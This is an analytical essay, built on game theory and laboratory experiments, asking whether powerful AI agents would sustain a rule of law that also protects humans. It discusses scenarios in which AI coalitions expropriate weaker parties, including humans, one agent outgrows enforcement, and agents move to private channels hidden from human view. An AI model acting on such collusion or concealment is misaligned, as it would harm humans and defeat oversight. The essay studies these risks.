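# When the rule of law would stay stable among many powerful AI agents

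## What a rule-of-law equilibrium is, and why it is asked of AI agents

A rule-of-law equilibrium is a situation in which each agent does best by obeying and enforcing known general rules, given that the others do so too. No higher authority makes them comply. Political scientists and economists developed the idea to explain how people keep order without a strong state, or keep a strong ruler within limits. Some writers hope that powerful AI systems would uphold such rules for their own reasons, and that the rules would also protect humans who could no longer uphold them themselves.

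The economist Robin Hanson put that hope forward in a short 2009 essay, *Prefer Law To Values*, which compared deciding what machines to build with deciding where to emigrate. A sensible emigrant looks for a place where skills earn a living, goods are cheap and robbery is rare, rather than for a nation of weak and sickly people or one chosen by how its citizens answer surveys about their values. While machines are not yet vastly more capable than people, humans are in roughly the emigrant's position and should want able, law-abiding trading partners. Later, humans resemble retirees who have little left to sell and need the locals to respect their property. Hanson argued that if the machines settle disputes among themselves by the same law that they apply to humans, humans could live comfortably on what they own even if the machines share few of their values.

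Hanson's follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, examines the reasons for fearing such machines. Trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who have little in common, even though fear of strangers is old and natural. Anyone with modest savings and secure property rights could still get by, though richer neighbours might outbid humans for scarce things such as a sea view. The remaining fears are war and theft, and Hanson concedes that nobody can guarantee that their decline over recent centuries will continue. To address them, Hanson proposes better ways to make commitments and monitor key acts. Hanson also advises that humans and machines live intermingled, so that alliances include both, and that the same institutions keep the peace within and between the two groups.

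Hanson's argument depends on "secure property rights". Hanson mentions in passing that most horses could not earn their keep once cars arrived. Humans, unlike horses, could live on savings, but only for as long as the machines respected their ownership. When Hanson restated the argument in *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of computer-emulated human minds, Econlib (2016), an economics site, called it "much weaker than it looks". Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, recalled that Hanson had not explained much about why law would hold once AI was far more powerful than people, though Grace had since come to agree in part. Human pensioners can rely on courts, police and other voters to protect their savings. What would keep the law in force once no human can enforce it?

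### Equilibria, repetition and shared expectations

Any answer has to come from the agents' own incentives. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the terms for describing them. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. For example, when everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left.

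Equilibria can be bad for everyone in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells David Hume's story of two farmers, here named Alan and Fiona, who each need the other's help with the harvest. Alan's corn ripens first. Once Fiona has helped him, he has nothing more to gain from her, so he won't help her in return. Fiona foresees this and does not help, and corn rots in both fields. As an illustration, suppose each farmer gets 3 if both help and 1 if neither does, while a farmer who takes help without returning it gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If Fiona helps, Alan gets 4 by refusing to help her and only 3 by helping, so he refuses. Fiona therefore gets 0 if she helps and 1 if she doesn't.

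A repeated game is the same interaction played again and again, and repetition can give Alan and Fiona a reason to help each other with the harvest. Suppose Fiona helps every year until Alan fails to help in return, then never helps again. Alan gets 3 every year if he keeps helping, or 4 this year and 1 in every later year if he cheats. Which is better for him depends on his discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period from now is worth today. At δ = 0.9, ten sacks of corn next year are worth nine sacks now. Helping for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Helping is at least as good whenever δ is 1/3 or more. At δ = 0.9, helping is worth 30 and cheating 13, so Alan helps. At δ = 0.2, helping is worth 3.75 and cheating 4.25, so he cheats.

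Impatience lowers the discount factor, and so does the chance that the relationship will end. If Alan thinks one of the farms may soon be sold, Fiona's future help counts for less. A final year that both can foresee is even worse for cooperation. Nobody helps in that year, so the threat to withhold help has no force in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

Repetition does not guarantee cooperation either, since never helping remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. Which equilibrium the farmers reach depends on what each expects of the other. The simplest version of this problem is a coordination game, in which each agent wants its choice to match the choices of others. Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store with four floors. They can meet on any floor, as long as both choose the same one. They need a focal point, an option that each chooses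 because each expects the other to notice it too. If both love coffee, they will probably meet at the coffee bar.

Such expectations rest on common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. For example, every student in a class may have heard privately that the instructor will be late and think that nobody else has. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know and can predict what they will do.

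Enforcing a rule raises the same difficulty. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) models a seller who deals with two buyers period after period and can profit by cheating either of them. Losing one buyer's business for a period is not enough to deter the seller, but losing both buyers' business makes cheating unprofitable. Each buyer is thus an enforcer, an agent whose help the other needs to punish a breach. But the buyers also lose something by boycotting, and one of them must accept that loss over a wrong done to the other. Neither will boycott without expecting the other to join in.

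The outcome changes if both buyers have one public rule about what counts as cheating and it is common knowledge that both follow it. If the rule deters enough of what each buyer objects to, both will boycott whenever the seller breaks it, and the seller, foreseeing this, deals honestly. The rule is then self-enforcing, because the parties follow it out of their own interest, without an outside enforcer. If either buyer loses confidence in the other, the seller goes back to cheating, even though nobody's payoffs have changed.

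### Law, and not merely peace

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) gives the basic demand of the rule of law as the requirement that people in authority exercise power within established public norms rather than on their own preferences. In the seventeenth century, John Locke contrasted standing laws known to the people with arbitrary decrees, which expose people to someone else's "sudden thoughts". A. V. Dicey, writing in 1885, emphasized that no one is above the law and that the same courts try everybody. Friedrich Hayek stressed in 1944 that rules announced beforehand let people foresee how authority will use force, and plan accordingly. Philosophers dispute whether the ideal also includes human rights or private property. The part that matters for AI agents is the shared requirement that known, general rules bind the strong.

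Unlike most of these writers, Hadfield and Weingast do not take a government for granted. They note that ancient Athens had a legal order without any specialised enforcement agency, as did, to varying degrees, medieval Iceland, the merchants of medieval Europe and gold-rush California before it had a state government. On their account, the rule of law is an equilibrium among institutions, beliefs and behaviour, rather than something that resides in courts or police. This is why the concept can apply to agents with no common superior.

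Peace among powerful agents is a much weaker condition than the rule of law. Two powerful agents may leave each other alone only because a fight would do them too much damage, and reopen every boundary whenever one of them sees an advantage. They may even keep the peace by dividing a third party's property between them. Orderly coordination is not enough either, because a consistent dictator can provide it, as Hadfield and Weingast remark of earlier models. AI agents could go without war for centuries and still not provide what Hanson's retirees need, a claim to property that holds against a powerful neighbour who wants it.

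One objection is that AI agents would have little use for law. The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, traces the value of general rules to human failings. People retain and process little information, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law. This is right about memory and processing but less convincing about coordination. The buyers in the boycott model need a rule because each has a private view of what counts as cheating and must predict what the other will do. Fast-thinking agents with different goals would have the same trouble. The objection would be stronger if such agents could inspect one another's plans directly.

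### Law among the strong and cover for the weak

Hopeful arguments tend to move from the claim that law would survive among the strong to the separate claim that it would cover the weak. Hadfield and Weingast derive from their model a property they call universality, which means that the rule must serve both buyers, because the boycott fails if either stays out. In a footnote, they add the important qualification that the rule has to protect only those who are essential to making enforcement effective.

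Adding a third buyer, whose purchases are too small for the seller to miss, introduces a weaker party to the model. Nobody needs her help to punish a breach. By their boycott, the two large buyers can sustain the rule "do not cheat anyone" or the rule "do not cheat a large buyer" equally well. Under the narrower rule, the seller cheats the small buyer every period without breaking the law, and the arrangement is stable. Athens, for example, had a legal order and was also a slave society.

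If the rule of law collapses among the strong, it will hardly protect anyone else, so the weak have a stake in its survival. But its survival among the strong doesn't by itself protect the weak. Hanson's advice to use the same institutions everywhere is meant to link the two, so that no agent could rob humans without damaging the law it relies on against its peers. However, "AI agents may not rob one another" is also a clear and general rule, and enforcers could coordinate on it without mentioning humans at all. Hanson's hope needs some reason why they would not, for instance that one expropriation invites the next.

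### Three tests of stability

In an equilibrium, no agent gains by departing alone, but a law among powerful agents also has to withstand agents who break it together. Suppose five equally strong agents each hold a territory, under a rule against seizing anyone else's. Assume for simplicity that strength adds up and the stronger side wins. If one agent seizes land, the other four can take it back, so the law can withstand a single rule-breaker provided they are willing to act.

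The same law may fail against a coalition. Three of the five could agree to seize the territories of the other two and share them, since the three are stronger together. The law would still pass the ordinary test for an equilibrium, because none of the three could gain by acting alone.

Finally, the balance of strength may change. Suppose one agent doubles its strength every year while the others grow no stronger. After two years it is as strong as the other four together, and after three it is twice as strong as they are. The rule and everyone's goals are the same, but the punishment that made the rule worth obeying no longer exists. The other four may well foresee this, which gives them a reason to act before it happens. A law can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

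### What the question assumes

There must be several agents or blocs with distinct goals. A thousand copies of one system that always act together count as one bloc. No bloc may be stronger than all the others combined. If three blocs have strengths of 4, 3 and 3, the largest faces a combined strength of 6. If the strengths are 7, 3 and 3, the largest can break the rules whenever it likes, and the problem becomes that of a single dominant AI. Each agent or bloc must also be able to harm others, which gives them both a reason to want rules and a means of punishing those who break them. Humans may own property or trade in such a world, but these premises give them no part in enforcement.

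AI agents today still act under laws that humans write and enforce. One such agent, Luna, sets prices and hires staff at a shop in San Francisco (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) calls such agents de facto subjects of law because they can comply with it or violate it, although they have no legal personhood. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems consciousness or personhood, or contain related provisions, and four states have passed them. Delaware is considering a small step in the other direction, a type of company whose legally recognised manager is an AI agent. It would start as a trial under state supervision, but by mid-November 2026 nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature.

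Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the present legal regime will probably trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which attacking is each side's best move whatever the other does. Kolt looks further ahead, to agents that use contracts and courts for their own tasks and eventually write, interpret and enforce law as well. If they ever do most of the enforcing, it will matter a good deal whose breaches they choose to punish.

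## How powerful agents can hold one another to limits

The boycott of a cheating seller fails if either buyer doesn't join, so the seller has a reason to buy one of them off. The political scientist Barry Weingast studied the same temptation with a ruler in place of the seller. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), he treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem that is hard to solve because citizens are not all in the same position.

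### The game and its payoffs

Weingast's game has three players, a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can rob nobody, rob both groups, or rob one and share the proceeds with the other. A and B see the ruler's move, and each then decides whether to resist or acquiesce without knowing the other's choice. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1 whether or not it works. Robbery fails only if both groups resist, which fits a ruler who is stronger than either group alone but weaker than the two together.

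*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) reports a series of laboratory tests of the game with the payoffs below. Each cell lists the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

| The ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
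| Rob A, share with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob B, share with A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler robs a group, the group loses 6 units, of which the ruler gets 3 and the other 3 are destroyed. If the ruler robs only one group, it gives 1 of its 3 units to the other group, the beneficiary, a strategy called divide and conquer. Each robbery lowers the three players' total payoff by 3, from 22 if the ruler robs nobody to 19 if it robs one group and 16 if it robs both.

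### One round

Suppose the players meet only once and the ruler robs both groups. A gets 2 by acquiescing, whatever B does. By resisting, A gets 7 if B also resists and 1 if B acquiesces, so A does best by doing whatever B does. The same is true for B. Both resisting and both acquiescing are therefore stable, and which one happens depends on what each group expects the other to do.

Divide and conquer removes that doubt. If the ruler robs A and shares with B, B gets 9 by acquiescing, 8 by resisting alone and 7 by resisting together with A. B therefore acquiesces whatever A does. A foresees this and acquiesces too, since resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. The ruler ends up with 8, compared with 6 if it robs nobody.

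The single round has three equilibria, leaving aside those in which players choose at random. In one, the ruler robs both groups and neither resists, because each expects the other to give in. In the other two, the ruler robs only one group, either A or B, and nobody resists. The ruler stops at one because the groups would resist together if both were robbed. Robbing nobody is the best outcome for the three taken together, but it is not an equilibrium because the ruler can always do better by robbing one group.

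In a single round, B would look on even without the bribe, because it would get 8 for looking on and 7 for helping A. The bribe matters only when the players expect to meet again.

### Many rounds

When the game is repeated, a trigger strategy can protect both groups. Fiona's plan to help with the harvest until the first time Alan lets her down is one such strategy. In Weingast's version, each group resists every robbery, whether of itself or of the other group, as long as the other has always done the same. Once either group acquiesces, the ruler robs both in every later period and neither resists again.

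When the ruler robs A and offers B a share, B can resist alongside A or keep the bribe. If B resists, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later period, because the ruler goes back to robbing nobody. With a discount factor of δ, that is worth 7 + 8δ/(1 − δ). If B keeps the bribe, it gets 9 now and 2 in every later period, which is worth 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Resisting is at least as good when δ is 1/4 or more. At δ = 0.9, resisting is worth 79 and keeping the bribe is worth 27. At δ = 0.2, the figures are 9 and 9.5, so B keeps the bribe. When both groups are patient enough, the ruler expects to get 0 from any attempt and leaves them alone.

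B defends A here to protect B's own property. A larger bribe raises the discount factor B needs to keep doing so. If the ruler offers B an amount b, the same calculation gives a threshold of (1 + b)/(7 + b). The threshold is 1/7 with no bribe and 0.4 if the ruler hands over all 3 units it took from A, which leaves the ruler with no gain from the robbery. The proceeds therefore can't cover a bribe large enough to sway a beneficiary whose discount factor is above 0.4.

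All of this depends on B believing that failing to help A would end B's own protection, and B may have no reason to believe it. Suppose everyone expects the ruler to rob A in every period, share the proceeds with B and never rob B. Suppose they also expect both groups to acquiesce unless the ruler robs both at once. This is also an equilibrium at any discount factor. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 80 to the ruler, 90 to B and 20 to A, while respect for everyone's property would be worth 60, 80 and 80. The ruler and B both prefer the robbery, however patient they are. A loses its property for ever, even though A is an enforcer and the ruler could not withstand A and B together.

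Cason and Mui add a difficulty that Weingast's analysis left out, which is that the ruler can also remember who did what. Some beneficiaries may dislike the robbery of others enough to give up money to stop it, which economists call having social preferences. Suppose B is such a beneficiary and joins A in resisting. The ruler can respond by making B the next victim and offering A the bribe.

B's total payoff now depends on whether A helps B resist in return. If A does not, B gets 7 in the first period, 1 in the second for resisting alone, and 2 in each period after that, which comes to 24.1 at δ = 0.9. If A does, B gets 7 in each of the first two periods, the ruler gives up, and B gets 8 in each later period, for a total of 78.1. Keeping the bribes would have given B 90, so B ends up with less even if A reciprocates. B will take the risk only if it minds the robbery itself, is patient, and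 thinks A is very likely to reciprocate.

### The same game without a ruler

When AI agents have no common superior, any agent or bloc might break the rules. Suppose three equally strong AI agents each hold property that yields 8 per period, and in each period one of them, at random, gets an opportunity to rob another. The attacker takes 6 from its victim, destroys 3 of that in the process, passes 1 to the third agent and keeps 2. That leaves the attacker with 10, the victim with 2 and the third agent with 9. If the other two resist together, the attacker gets 0 and they get 7 each.

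The trigger strategy still works, but agents must be more patient. If each agent is attacker, victim and beneficiary equally often after a breakdown of law, each averages 7 per period, only 1 less than under the law. An agent that accepts a bribe gains 2 today and loses 1 in every later period, so it will resist only if its discount factor is at least 2/3. Under a ruler, the groups needed a discount factor of only 1/4, because they expected only to be robbed after a breakdown, whereas these agents also expect to do some of the robbing and so have less to lose.

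The rule of law is less stable when agents have unequal prospects. Suppose an agent is so well defended that it is the victim in fewer than one period in five, and it attacks and accepts bribes equally often in the rest. Its average payoff without law is more than 8 per period, so however patient it is, it would have no selfish reason to defend the law. Humans who cannot attack and have no part in enforcement would be at the other extreme, because they could only be victims. The strong agents could extend the law to these humans, as the large buyers could to the small one. But strong agents have a stake in one another's safety because they take turns being the victim, and that doesn't give them a stake in the safety of humans.

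Having more agents may help. Suppose there are six equal agents, and a breach fails if three of the other five resist. The victim will resist if others join it, so the attacker must bribe three of the remaining four to stay out. At 1 unit each, the bribes would use up the attacker's entire gain of 3 units. But each of those four can hope that the others will resist instead, a temptation that does not arise when everyone's help is essential.

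Some of the game's assumptions carry over to AI agents fairly well. They too would lose something by resisting, whether they fight, cut off trade or lend computing power to the victim. Many breaches would be visible, since it is difficult to seize a data centre in secret. However, copying a rival's designs might go unnoticed for a long time, and agents cannot resist a breach they have not noticed. They would also have to agree that what they saw was a breach.

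Weingast's game assumes that every period begins with the same balance of strength, which is doubtful for AI agents. In the game, a victim that has just lost most of its income is as useful an ally in the next period as it was before. But an AI agent that robbed another could spend the proceeds on chips, and a beneficiary that acquiesced once might find that it and the victim were no longer strong enough to resist. A far-sighted beneficiary would foresee this and resist earlier than the game predicts, while a short-sighted one would miss the last chance to resist. The game also treats each player as a single decision-maker and excludes bargains in which two agents agree in advance to rob a third.

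### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested whether people reach the good equilibrium with 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. Of these, 378 played repeated versions of the game. The other 144 had played in earlier sessions with new partners in every period, which comes close to playing a single round. Each student remained either a ruler or a citizen throughout a session of roughly 50 periods. The instructions used neutral words, so the ruler chose an "earnings square" and the citizens chose X or Y. Students played for real money, typically earning US$25 to US$40 each at Purdue.

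The experimenters varied how long the same three people stayed together. In half of the arrangements, the two citizens could also tell each other whether they intended to resist after seeing the ruler's move. These messages were not binding, and the ruler knew about them but could not read them. The table gives averages from period 21 onwards, after the players had had time to learn. Joint resistance means that both citizens resisted a divide-and-conquer robbery.

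| How long the same three played together | Periods with a robbery, no messages | Periods with a robbery, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 8 periods | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| A random number, 8 expected | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 periods | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

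When rulers robbed both citizens in the first ten periods, the two resisted together 69% of the time. Rulers soon learned to rob only one, and after those ten periods 95.5% of robberies had a single victim.

Repetition alone did little to stop rulers from robbing people. In the matches of random length, the experimenter threw an eight-sided die after each period and ended the match on an 8. A 7/8 chance of continuing has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 1/4 that the trigger strategy requires. Respect for property was therefore a possible equilibrium, but rulers still robbed someone in 87.9% of periods, which does not differ significantly from the rate with new partners every time. The rate fell clearly when the same partners played together for fifty periods, but only to about two thirds.

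Sessions varied widely around these averages. The robbery rate was above 93% in five of the six sessions with matches of random length and no messages, but 40.4% in the sixth. Players with identical incentives can evidently settle into very different habits, as one would expect in a game with several equilibria.

Repetition seems to have helped so little in large part because rulers remembered who had resisted. Cason and Mui looked at eight-period matches in which robbery persisted and the beneficiary had resisted alone in the first period. In 8 of these 9 matches, the ruler then made that beneficiary the victim. Rulers also targeted the beneficiary in 10 of 13 matches where beneficiary and victim had resisted together.

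To test whether this threat kept beneficiaries quiet, the experimenters ran further eight-period matches in which they shuffled the citizens' labels every period. The same three people still played together, but the ruler could no longer tell which citizen had resisted as a beneficiary. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2% of the time, up from 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. This is good evidence that the threat had deterred them, because only the ruler's ability to single someone out had changed.

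Yet resistance was often worthwhile. In 30 of the eight-period matches, the ruler tried divide and conquer at least once but had stopped robbing by the end. The beneficiary had resisted in 26 of those 30 matches.

### Why the favoured party's word matters

If players are purely selfish, messages should make no difference in a single round, because the beneficiary gets the most by acquiescing and a promise to resist is therefore not credible. But messages reduced the robbery rate from 92.5% to 75.3% when partners changed every period. They also reduced it in all three repeated versions, although the drop in the eight-period matches was only marginally significant.

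The records of who said what help explain this. Together they cover 2,312 divide-and-conquer robberies. When both citizens announced that they would resist, they resisted together in 337 of 571 cases (59%). When only the beneficiary announced it, they resisted together in 33 of 173 cases (19%). When only the victim did, they resisted together in 25 of 1,107 cases (2%), and when neither did, they resisted together in none of 461 cases.

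A victim's announcement that it will resist carries little information, since almost any victim would like to resist if it had company. Victims announced resistance 73% of the time, and beneficiaries only 32%. The victim learns from a beneficiary's announcement something it could not otherwise know, which is whether this beneficiary would accept a loss to stop a robbery. A selfish beneficiary has no reason to fake such a message, because it wants the robbery to succeed and gains nothing by drawing the victim into a hopeless fight. Messages therefore let a willing beneficiary and a victim find each other before either takes a risk, whereas resisting first and hoping for company exposes both to the ruler. Messages also reduced the share of robberies that only one citizen resisted, from 28–42% to 22–29%.

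The students chose their own messages, so these counts cannot prove that a promise caused the resistance that followed it. A beneficiary who meant to resist anyway would probably have said so. The comparison between sessions is stronger evidence because the experimenters decided who could send messages. Communication did not eliminate the problem, since four in ten mutual promises did not end in joint resistance, and rulers still robbed someone in 44% of periods in the best arrangement.

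### From students to AI agents

A powerful AI agent may be a bloc of many systems, so it matters whether groups play the coordinated resistance game as individuals do. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced every individual decision-maker with a group. Victims and beneficiaries resisted at the same rate as individuals had, rulers used divide and conquer as often, and communication again helped. The earlier results are therefore less likely to have depended on students deciding alone, though groups of students are still very different from blocs of AI systems.

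The most transferable result is that players with every incentive to uphold a law may still fail to do so, because the game has several equilibria. Greater intelligence does not remove this difficulty. An AI agent that can compute the trigger strategy can also compute the equilibrium in which A permanently loses its property, and it still has to guess which of the two the other agents expect.

We can learn much less about AI agents from the rates themselves. They depend on how many students were willing to lose a little money to stop an injustice, in a game where the stakes were an afternoon's pay and rulers did not grow stronger by robbing. AI agents might have no such willingness, in which case messages could not reveal it and the explanation that best fits the students' behaviour would not apply. Selfish but patient agents could still use messages to agree on a trigger strategy, but the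 experiments were not designed to distinguish that from using messages to reveal a willingness to sacrifice.

Developers might also train AI agents to resist the robbery of others even when doing so leaves them worse off. The experiments suggest that such agents would do best if they could recognise one another without being recognised by the agent they might have to resist. Cason and Mui point out that rulers have good reason to make their subjects' communications observable, so that they can identify those who plan to resist. An AI agent preparing a breach would have the same reason to read its rivals' messages. Private channels would make that harder, but they would also make it harder for humans to see what the agents were planning.

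## What a shared rule must be like for enforcers to rely on it

In Weingast's game, everyone can see whether the ruler has robbed someone, but real enforcers may disagree about that. If one AI agent buys up all the spare electricity near a rival's data centre, a second agent might see ordinary business where a third sees an attack. Neither can count on the other's help until it knows how the other will judge the purchase.

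In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) build their model of a seller and two buyers around disagreement over which deliveries are wrongful. A manufacturer that keeps no stock may consider a two-day delay a serious breach, while a buyer with a full warehouse hardly notices it. Each buyer judges deliveries by a private standard, so neither the seller nor the other buyer can predict its judgments. The model therefore adds an institution, such as a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, that publicly labels deliveries as wrongful or not but has no power to punish anyone. In their 2014 article, Hadfield and Weingast call it a classification institution, a term they took from machine learning, where a classifier sorts data into categories, as a spam filter does with email.

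### How many boycotters it takes

In each period, each buyer pays a price P in advance, and an honest delivery costs the seller c. By cheating one buyer, the seller saves c. A buyer that boycotts buys nothing for one period, so the seller loses a profit of P − c one period later, which is worth δ(P − c) today. If only one buyer boycotts, cheating pays when c is greater than δ(P − c), or equivalently when c is greater than δP/(1 + δ). If both boycott, cheating does not pay as long as c is less than 2δ(P − c), or 2δP/(1 + 2δ). One boycotter therefore fails to deter the seller and two succeed when

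δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

With P = 10 and δ = 0.9, this range runs from about 4.74 to 6.43. If c = 5.5, the seller gains 5.5 by cheating and loses 4.05 if one buyer boycotts or 8.1 if both do. If c were below 4.74, each buyer could deter the seller alone. If c were above 6.43, the two buyers could not deter the seller even with a perfect rule.

The same reasoning extends to k boycotters of equal size, who can deter the seller when c is less than kδP/(1 + kδ).

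| Number of boycotters | Largest saving they can deter (P = 10, δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 6.43 |
| 3 | 7.30 |
| 5 | 8.18 |
| 10 | 9.00 |

The more an agent can gain from a breach, the more enforcers have to agree that it is one. Deterring a breach that saves the agent 8 takes five boycotters, all of whom must classify the delivery in the same way. Each additional boycotter raises the largest saving that a boycott can deter, but by less than the one before, and this limit never quite reaches the price.

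### Why a buyer boycotts over someone else's wrong

A buyer that boycotts a seller for cheating gives up a purchase it would still profit from, and can't undo the harm. Hadfield and Weingast's explanation is that the buyers boycott to show each other that they still find the rule worth enforcing. Each is unsure whether the other does, because the buyers' views are private and may change. If one buyer doesn't join a boycott, the other concludes that the first no longer finds the rule worth enforcing, and stops boycotting too. The seller then cheats whenever it can. Each buyer boycotts to prevent this, even when it was not the victim.

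An enforcer will rely on a shared rule only if the rule is close enough to its own view of what counts as a wrong. Suppose a buyer pays 10 for a delivery that is worth 15 to it if good and nothing if wrongful, and an undeterred seller cheats each buyer one time in five. The buyer then gains 2 per period on average. A rule that covered everything the buyer considers wrongful would raise this to 5. A rule that covers a share r of those wrongs adds 3r per period.

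At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a gain of 3r in every period from the next one onwards is worth 27r today, where r is the share of the wrongs a buyer cares about that the rule covers. A buyer gives up 2 by joining a boycott, so it joins if r is at least 2/27, or about 7%. Starting a boycott requires a higher r. In the 2011 version of the model, the first buyer announces the rule it is following and boycotts for two periods, and the second buyer can join in the second. With the same numbers, the first buyer needs an r of about 16% if it is certain that the other will join, and 31% if it thinks the chance is 50%. At δ = 0.5, the second buyer needs 67%, and the first would not start a boycott under any rule.

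Patient enforcers will therefore accept a rather bad rule if the alternative is no law at all. With these numbers, both buyers would find it worthwhile to enforce a rule that protects one of them against every wrong and the other against only one in ten. So stability does not require equal protection, even when both enforcers are indispensable. However, the model leaves out competition between rules. An enforcer that expected the others to accept a better rule could hold out for it.

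### From the enforcers' needs to the features of law

Hadfield and Weingast derive a list of legal attributes by asking what a buyer must know before it gives up a purchase. The buyer must know how the rule classifies what the seller did, so the rule and past rulings must be public. It must also expect the other buyer and the seller to classify it the same way, so the rule must be clear and free of contradictions, and someone must make the final decision in hard cases. In medieval Iceland this was an official called the Law Speaker, and in modern legal systems it is usually a single supreme court.

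Buyers who join the boycott give something up now and benefit later, so the rule must be stable. The seller needs it to stay the same only between a delivery and the judgement on it, but the buyers need it to last much longer, because they are boycotting in return for years of protection. The buyers must also be able to expect future rulings to follow from the published rule and apply to conduct after its publication.

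No institution could list in advance every delivery that some buyer might consider wrongful. For example, people who wrote rules on late delivery when every manufacturer kept stock could not have foreseen how a short delay would affect one that keeps none. The rule must therefore be general enough that a buyer can reason from its principles or past rulings to a new case. It must also be impartial, meaning that the result doesn't depend on who applies it. A judge with a stake in the outcome would be hard to predict, which is one reason a buyer can't offer its own opinions as the shared rule. Finally, a buyer whose circumstances nobody else knows needs an open process in which it can present evidence and argue its case. Publishing the reasons for the ruling helps others predict the next one.

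Legal philosophers have long drawn up similar lists, often on grounds of fairness or human dignity. Here the same features come from the practical needs of selfish enforcers, so the argument is relevant to AI agents that care about neither fairness nor dignity. The proof assumes that everyone can consult the rule for free and that its labels are clear and lasting. It shows that such a rule is sufficient for deterrence, but not that every feature on the list is necessary. The case for impartial reasoning and an open process is informal, and Hadfield and Weingast present much of it as conjecture. *What is Law?*, a summary of the paper on the law-and-economics site Truth on the Market, describes the model as an existence proof rather than an empirical prediction.

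It is also an open question how much ambiguity such a system could survive, though Hadfield and Weingast suspect it is little. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose each buyer independently judges a certain delivery wrongful, and boycotts the seller, with probability q. If P = 10, δ = 0.9 and the seller saves c = 5.5 by cheating, the expected loss from boycotts is 8.1q, so q must exceed 68% to deter cheating. If c is 6.2, closer to its upper limit, q must exceed 91%.

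Ambiguity also makes it harder to tell why a buyer didn't join a boycott. If the rule is clear, the buyer has evidently given up on it, but if the rule is ambiguous, the buyer may have read the case differently. The other buyers might have to go through several failed boycotts before they knew which explanation was right.

### Whose help is essential

Hadfield and Weingast write in their 2014 article that a rule both buyers will enforce requires "eliminating systems of privilege that differentiate among people", but they withdraw much of this claim in a footnote about essential enforcers. They had illustrated the footnote's point in 2011 with two buyers from the elite and a peasant. Because nobody needs the peasant's boycott, the law may leave the peasant out.

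The footnote should be given more weight than the sentence it qualifies, because it follows from the incentives. Suppose the peasant pays 1 for a delivery that costs the seller 0.55. By cheating the peasant, the seller saves 0.55 and risks future business worth only about 0.41 today, so cheating is profitable. A boycott by a single large buyer would cost the seller 4.05, far more than is needed to deter the cheating. Each large buyer could therefore protect the peasant by itself, but under a law that covers only the elite it has no reason to, because its own protection depends on how it responds to wrongs against the other large buyer.

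A law that covers the peasant can also be stable. If the large buyers treat all wrongs as breaches of one rule, a buyer that ignored a wrong done to the peasant would cast doubt on its commitment to the whole rule. This would no longer be true if everyone came to regard wrongs against peasants as a separate matter. The peasant's safety therefore depends on which rule the large buyers happen to share, and the peasant cannot influence their choice through a boycott.

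Uncertainty about who will be needed could change this. Hadfield and Weingast mention a case with three buyers in which the seller will be able to sell to only two of them in the next period, and any two are equally likely. Suppose all three are the same size, with P = 10, c = 5.5 and δ = 0.9 again. If only A and B are willing to boycott, the seller expects to lose 5.4 by cheating, slightly less than the 5.5 it saves. If C is willing too, the expected loss is 8.1. A and B therefore need C to deter cheating, so the rule has to be worth enforcing for C too. Humans would gain from this uncertainty only if powerful AI agents thought they might one day need human help to enforce the rule.

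An agent can be strong without being essential. If all three buyers will be in the market next period and any two of them can deter the seller, A and B can enforce a law that leaves out C, even though C is as large as either of them.

### Law as a focal point

Some theories require less of law. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) considers a country in which drivers have no convention about which side of the road to use. The state announces "Drive on the right" and threatens no penalty. The announcement creates a focal point by leading each driver to expect that the others will obey, and drivers may then obey simply out of self-interest.

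Experiments with people offer some support. In one that McAdams reviews, two players had to choose the same option out of three, and a message from the experimenters raised their success rate from 40% to 98%. In another, with four players, messages from a randomly chosen leader raised it from 17.8% to 78.9%. Messages can also coordinate players whose interests partly conflict. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler 2003) used a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both lose if neither does. A message that highlighted one outcome tended to bring it about, even when an openly random mechanical process had chosen the message. These results show that a signal needs little authority to coordinate people. McAdams acknowledges that the earlier experiments did not involve law and give his theory only indirect support.

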